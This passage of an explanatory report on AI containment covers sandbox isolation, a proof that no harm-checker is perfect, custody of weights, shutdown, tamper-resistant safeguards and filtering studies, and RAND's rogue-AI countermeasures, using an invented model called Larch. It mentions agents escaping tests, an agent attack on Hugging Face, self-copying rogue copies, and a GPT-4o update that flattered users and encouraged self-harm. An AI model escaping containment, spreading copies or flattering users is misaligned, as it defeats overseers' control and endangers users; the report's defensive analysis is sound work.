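The operator of the machine that carries out an agent's commands can isolate that machine. Complete isolation is simple but makes most agents useless. Alfonseca and colleagues give the extreme example of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and point out that people would lose the benefits of whatever they locked inside. A coding agent has to read a customer's files, fetch software and send back its work, so in practice the operator chooses which channels to leave open.

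Isolation fails when a channel leads further than the operator realised, as with OpenAI's internal software service, or when someone leaves a channel open by mistake, as in Anthropic's tests. Deployment makes such failures more likely because thousands of customers now set up the machines, and some let agents run commands directly on their laptops.

### The proof that no checker can be perfect

In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, which they call Harm, that always determines correctly, for any program and input, whether running the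 program on that input will harm anyone.

Their proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, sealed off from the world.
2. Do something that harms people.

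Step 1 hurts nobody, so the new program causes harm exactly when T stops and step 2 runs. If Harm existed, anyone could apply it to the new program and learn whether T stops. No procedure can settle that for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is valid, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests because it concerns a procedure that handles every possible program. *The Opaque Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that the halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from predicting a particular program, such as one that prints "hello world". Some harder cases can be settled too. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. When they wrote, mathematicians believed that about 40 programs with five internal states would never stop, but couldn't prove it. An online collaboration settled all the five-state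 cases in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

Harm also has to catch every dangerous program and pass every safe one. An operator can drop the second requirement and use a checker that blocks whatever it can't prove safe. This will frustrate customers, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Engineers already prove properties of restricted programs, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think this can't help with a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. Larch, the example model, is more restricted when it runs in a sandbox, because its operator chooses its inputs and can stop it after a set number of steps.

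A sandbox doesn't depend on predicting what a program will do. A machine with no connection to the outside can't break into another company's servers, whatever program it runs. Prediction becomes necessary when someone has to decide which of the system's outputs to let out. They then have to work out what a piece of code or advice will do in the world, which would be hard even without the limits on computation that Turing and Church proved.

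Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of ordinary programs without formal guarantees and are rightly confident that almost nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it needs evidence about how such systems behave, because their theorem applies to a phone app as much as to a superintelligence.

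### Custody

A developer keeps custody of a model by restricting who and what can read the weights and limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold them. A cloud company or customer that also stores the weights shares the job of protecting them.

Limits on outgoing data work well for large models because their answers are much smaller than their weights. As an invented example, suppose Larch's weights take up 1 TB and its servers send customers a billion tokens a day. At about four bytes each, that is 4 GB of text. If the developer capped outgoing data at 4 GB a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 250 days to copy out the weights. Compressing the weights tenfold would reduce this to 25 days, which still leaves time to notice the theft. A service that also sends out images or large files would need a higher cap.

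Custody is also fragile because ordinary training already creates many copies of a model, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Developers run the model on many chips at once and save numerous checkpoints. Every copy needs protection, because losing custody of even one can't be undone.

A developer can't easily prove that it has deleted a model. Once other governments know that the model exists, they have no reliable way to check that every copy is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and notes that a developer could keep a secret copy far more easily than an outsider could steal one. The people who asked OpenAI to prove that no copy of its research model had left were asking for something similar, and inspecting OpenAI's own machines could not rule out a copy on someone else's computer.

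### Shutdown

The developer of a hosted model can stop inference without understanding what the model is doing or why, and can replace a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside evaluations found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

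A developer can't shut down copies on other people's machines, and shutting down an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Shutdown also works only if the developer knows where each version is running.

Hesitation could be a bigger problem. If hospitals and banks depend on Larch, its developer will be reluctant to switch it off because of an ambiguous alert. Barnett expects the immediate downsides of restraint to grow as societies build AI into their economies and armed forces. Smaller switches that suspend one account or one family of research models help because people are more willing to use them.

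### Limits that travel with the weights

Once a stranger has the weights, the developer can rely only on restrictions built into the model. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice describes published models as hard to monitor and encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release.

The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. This may deter casual users, but it doesn't contain a published model, because other people can alter it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals survive by applying nine kinds of alteration to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra protection. It scored the results from 0, for harmless responses, to 1, for detailed and convincing answers to harmful requests. It counted only versions that lost no more than a tenth of their score on a general test, to exclude models that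 the alterations had broken. Every model scored above 0.74 under the alteration that affected it most.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on biology that someone could misuse, then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter used a list of terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests.

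O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, whereas people could undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. That is still a small amount of retraining, about 0.05% of the tokens the models originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good data would be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The harmless substitute data and tests they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

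A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and no combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best when it removes a whole area of science. It does little about general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This uncertainty matters because the agents in the main test escapes of 2026 were doing hacking exercises.

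Later experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual medical tokens from the training data while leaving the rest of each document in place. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 7,000 times less computing. When whole documents were removed instead, the factor was about 30. Both methods became more effective as the models got larger.

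In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering and trained models against some of the text they had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering with suppression during training |
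|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, retraining took about 20 times as long after suppression as after filtering alone. It still took only 2.09 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in *Deep Ignorance*, which look much better, because the tests differ. O'Brien and colleagues asked their model questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the wording of medical papers. A model can get better at this partly by picking up the papers' style. When Glarou and Jaggi continued retraining for about eight times as long, the suppressed model still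 did worse on medical questions than the one with filtering alone.

A developer might also want to keep the knowledge for trusted customers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a model so that knowledge of one subject collects in parts that the developer can later remove. This made training about 5% less efficient for general knowledge and 38% less efficient for subjects close to the removed one, compared with 7% for those subjects with a weak filter and 67% with a strict one. A developer could host the complete model and publish the reduced one.

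Only the developer can add these limits, and it has to do so before the weights leave its control. If a thief takes an unfinished model, filtering has an advantage over refusal training because it affects every checkpoint from the beginning. But nobody has shown that filtering works on models as large as the most capable ones. Casper and colleagues expect that people with enough data and retraining will always be able to undo a model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of both they need.

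### Defences outside the model

People who never controlled Larch can still limit what a copy of it does. A company that rents out computers can check its customers and investigate suspicious use. Software owners can repair flaws, and banks can freeze accounts. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* contrasts this approach with containing an AI at its source. If defenders could stop a hostile AI whenever it tried to do harm, it wouldn't matter whether the AI had escaped or someone had released it on purpose.

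In Crawley and Tanaka's growth model, defenders don't have to find every copy at once. If each copy has a 20% chance per day of adding another, and owners remove 15% of copies a day, the population grows by 5% a day. If patches halve the chance of success, it shrinks by 5% a day instead, and 1,000 copies fall to about one in 135 days. If owners also double the rate of removal, this takes 31 days. The example shows how two partial defences can work faster together than either would alone, but these rates are invented, and copies could do serious damage in a month.

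Screening by rental companies misses people who own their chips. Barnett wants governments to discourage direct sales to small buyers and promote remote access to large data centres, where most AI computing power already is. This would work better for controlling training than for controlling finished models, because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Small models need even less computing power, as Anthropic's experiment with TV boxes showed.

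Outside defenders also need to identify the attacker. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on uncontrolled agents, where participants learned what they were facing only about a week into the scenario. OpenAI took about as long to trace the real attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

### What governments can still do after a release

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. *The Closing Window* examines what options governments would have if they decided that a model was catastrophically dangerous, and finds that those options shrink quickly.

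If a developer has built a model but not released it, a government can monitor the developer's computers for attempts to remove the weights, though someone may already have taken a copy. If the weights have reached a small group, the authorities might stop them from spreading further but would struggle to confirm that they had. Once a model is public and small enough to run on unmonitored chips, preventing its use could be effectively impossible. A dangerous model that could also copy itself and obtain its own computers might be extraordinarily hard to shut down.

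Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare before anyone trains such a model, by tracking chips, developing ways to monitor their use and negotiating inspections with rival countries. This follows if the goal is near-certainty that nobody ever runs the model. Barnett acknowledges that the plan is less useful to governments that would accept much less certainty, and that some self-copying systems could spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. For example, a government could do a lot to reduce break-ins by people using GLM-5.3 by helping hospitals and small businesses install patches, even though it couldn't recall the model.

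RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent threat of catastrophe. It considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

| Measure | Intended effect | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI needs | Widespread damage to power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation |
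| Shutting down the internet | Copies can no longer spread or coordinate easily | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, industry and the armed forces |
| Releasing specialised AI tools | The tools use up the AI's computing power or delete its copies | The tools may themselves get out of control |

Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong enough electromagnetic pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, the damage to computers is hard to predict. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centres may be better protected than the power grid that everyone else depends on.

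Engineers built the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private and satellite links would remain. A shutdown wouldn't remove any copies of the AI system. People would have to find and delete them while coordinating without the internet.

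Vermeer considers AI tools more promising but highly speculative. A tool that hunted copies of a rogue AI could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take computing power wherever it could. But restrictions that kept the tool under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable and that governments should plan a joint response before a crisis. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would make far more sense if investigators knew where the copies were. Its pessimistic findings therefore don't apply to a dozen copies on rented servers.

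### The four cases with one model

Suppose Larch is a hosted model whose developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data. The grid shows what each kind of containment can still do after something gets out. In the last column, Larch's own weights have gotten out and a copy is supporting itself.

| | Only actions get out | A harness and a valid key get out | The weights get out | A copy sustains itself |
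|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Closing the route cuts off the agent | Resealing the test machine doesn't affect the outside harness | Only the new holder can isolate the copy | Only the machine's owner can isolate it |
| Custody | Still holds | Still holds | Lost for good | Lost for good |
| Shutdown | Stops the agent, but not programs it left behind | Cancelling the key stops access to Larch | Stops only the developer's own service | Doesn't affect the copy |
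| Built-in limits | Help with biology, not with hacking | The same | Help until someone retrains the copy or supplies the missing information | Help until the copy finds the information or someone retrains it |
| Outside defences | Victims repair flaws and replace passwords | The same, and the harness's host can remove it | Rental companies can refuse to run it, and likely targets can prepare | Owners can remove copies faster than new ones appear |

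The limits built into Larch still help after its weights leave the developer's control, but the developer had to choose them before knowing how Larch would get out or what anyone would use it for.

If an agent running on Larch installed a Qwen model on someone's server instead of a copy of Larch, Larch's developer would still control Larch's weights and could still shut Larch down, but neither would affect the Qwen copy.

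The grid also changes if the developer publishes Larch. The developer deliberately gives up custody and shutdown, but everyone who downloads Larch can isolate, guard and switch off their own copy, even if the developer has gone out of business.
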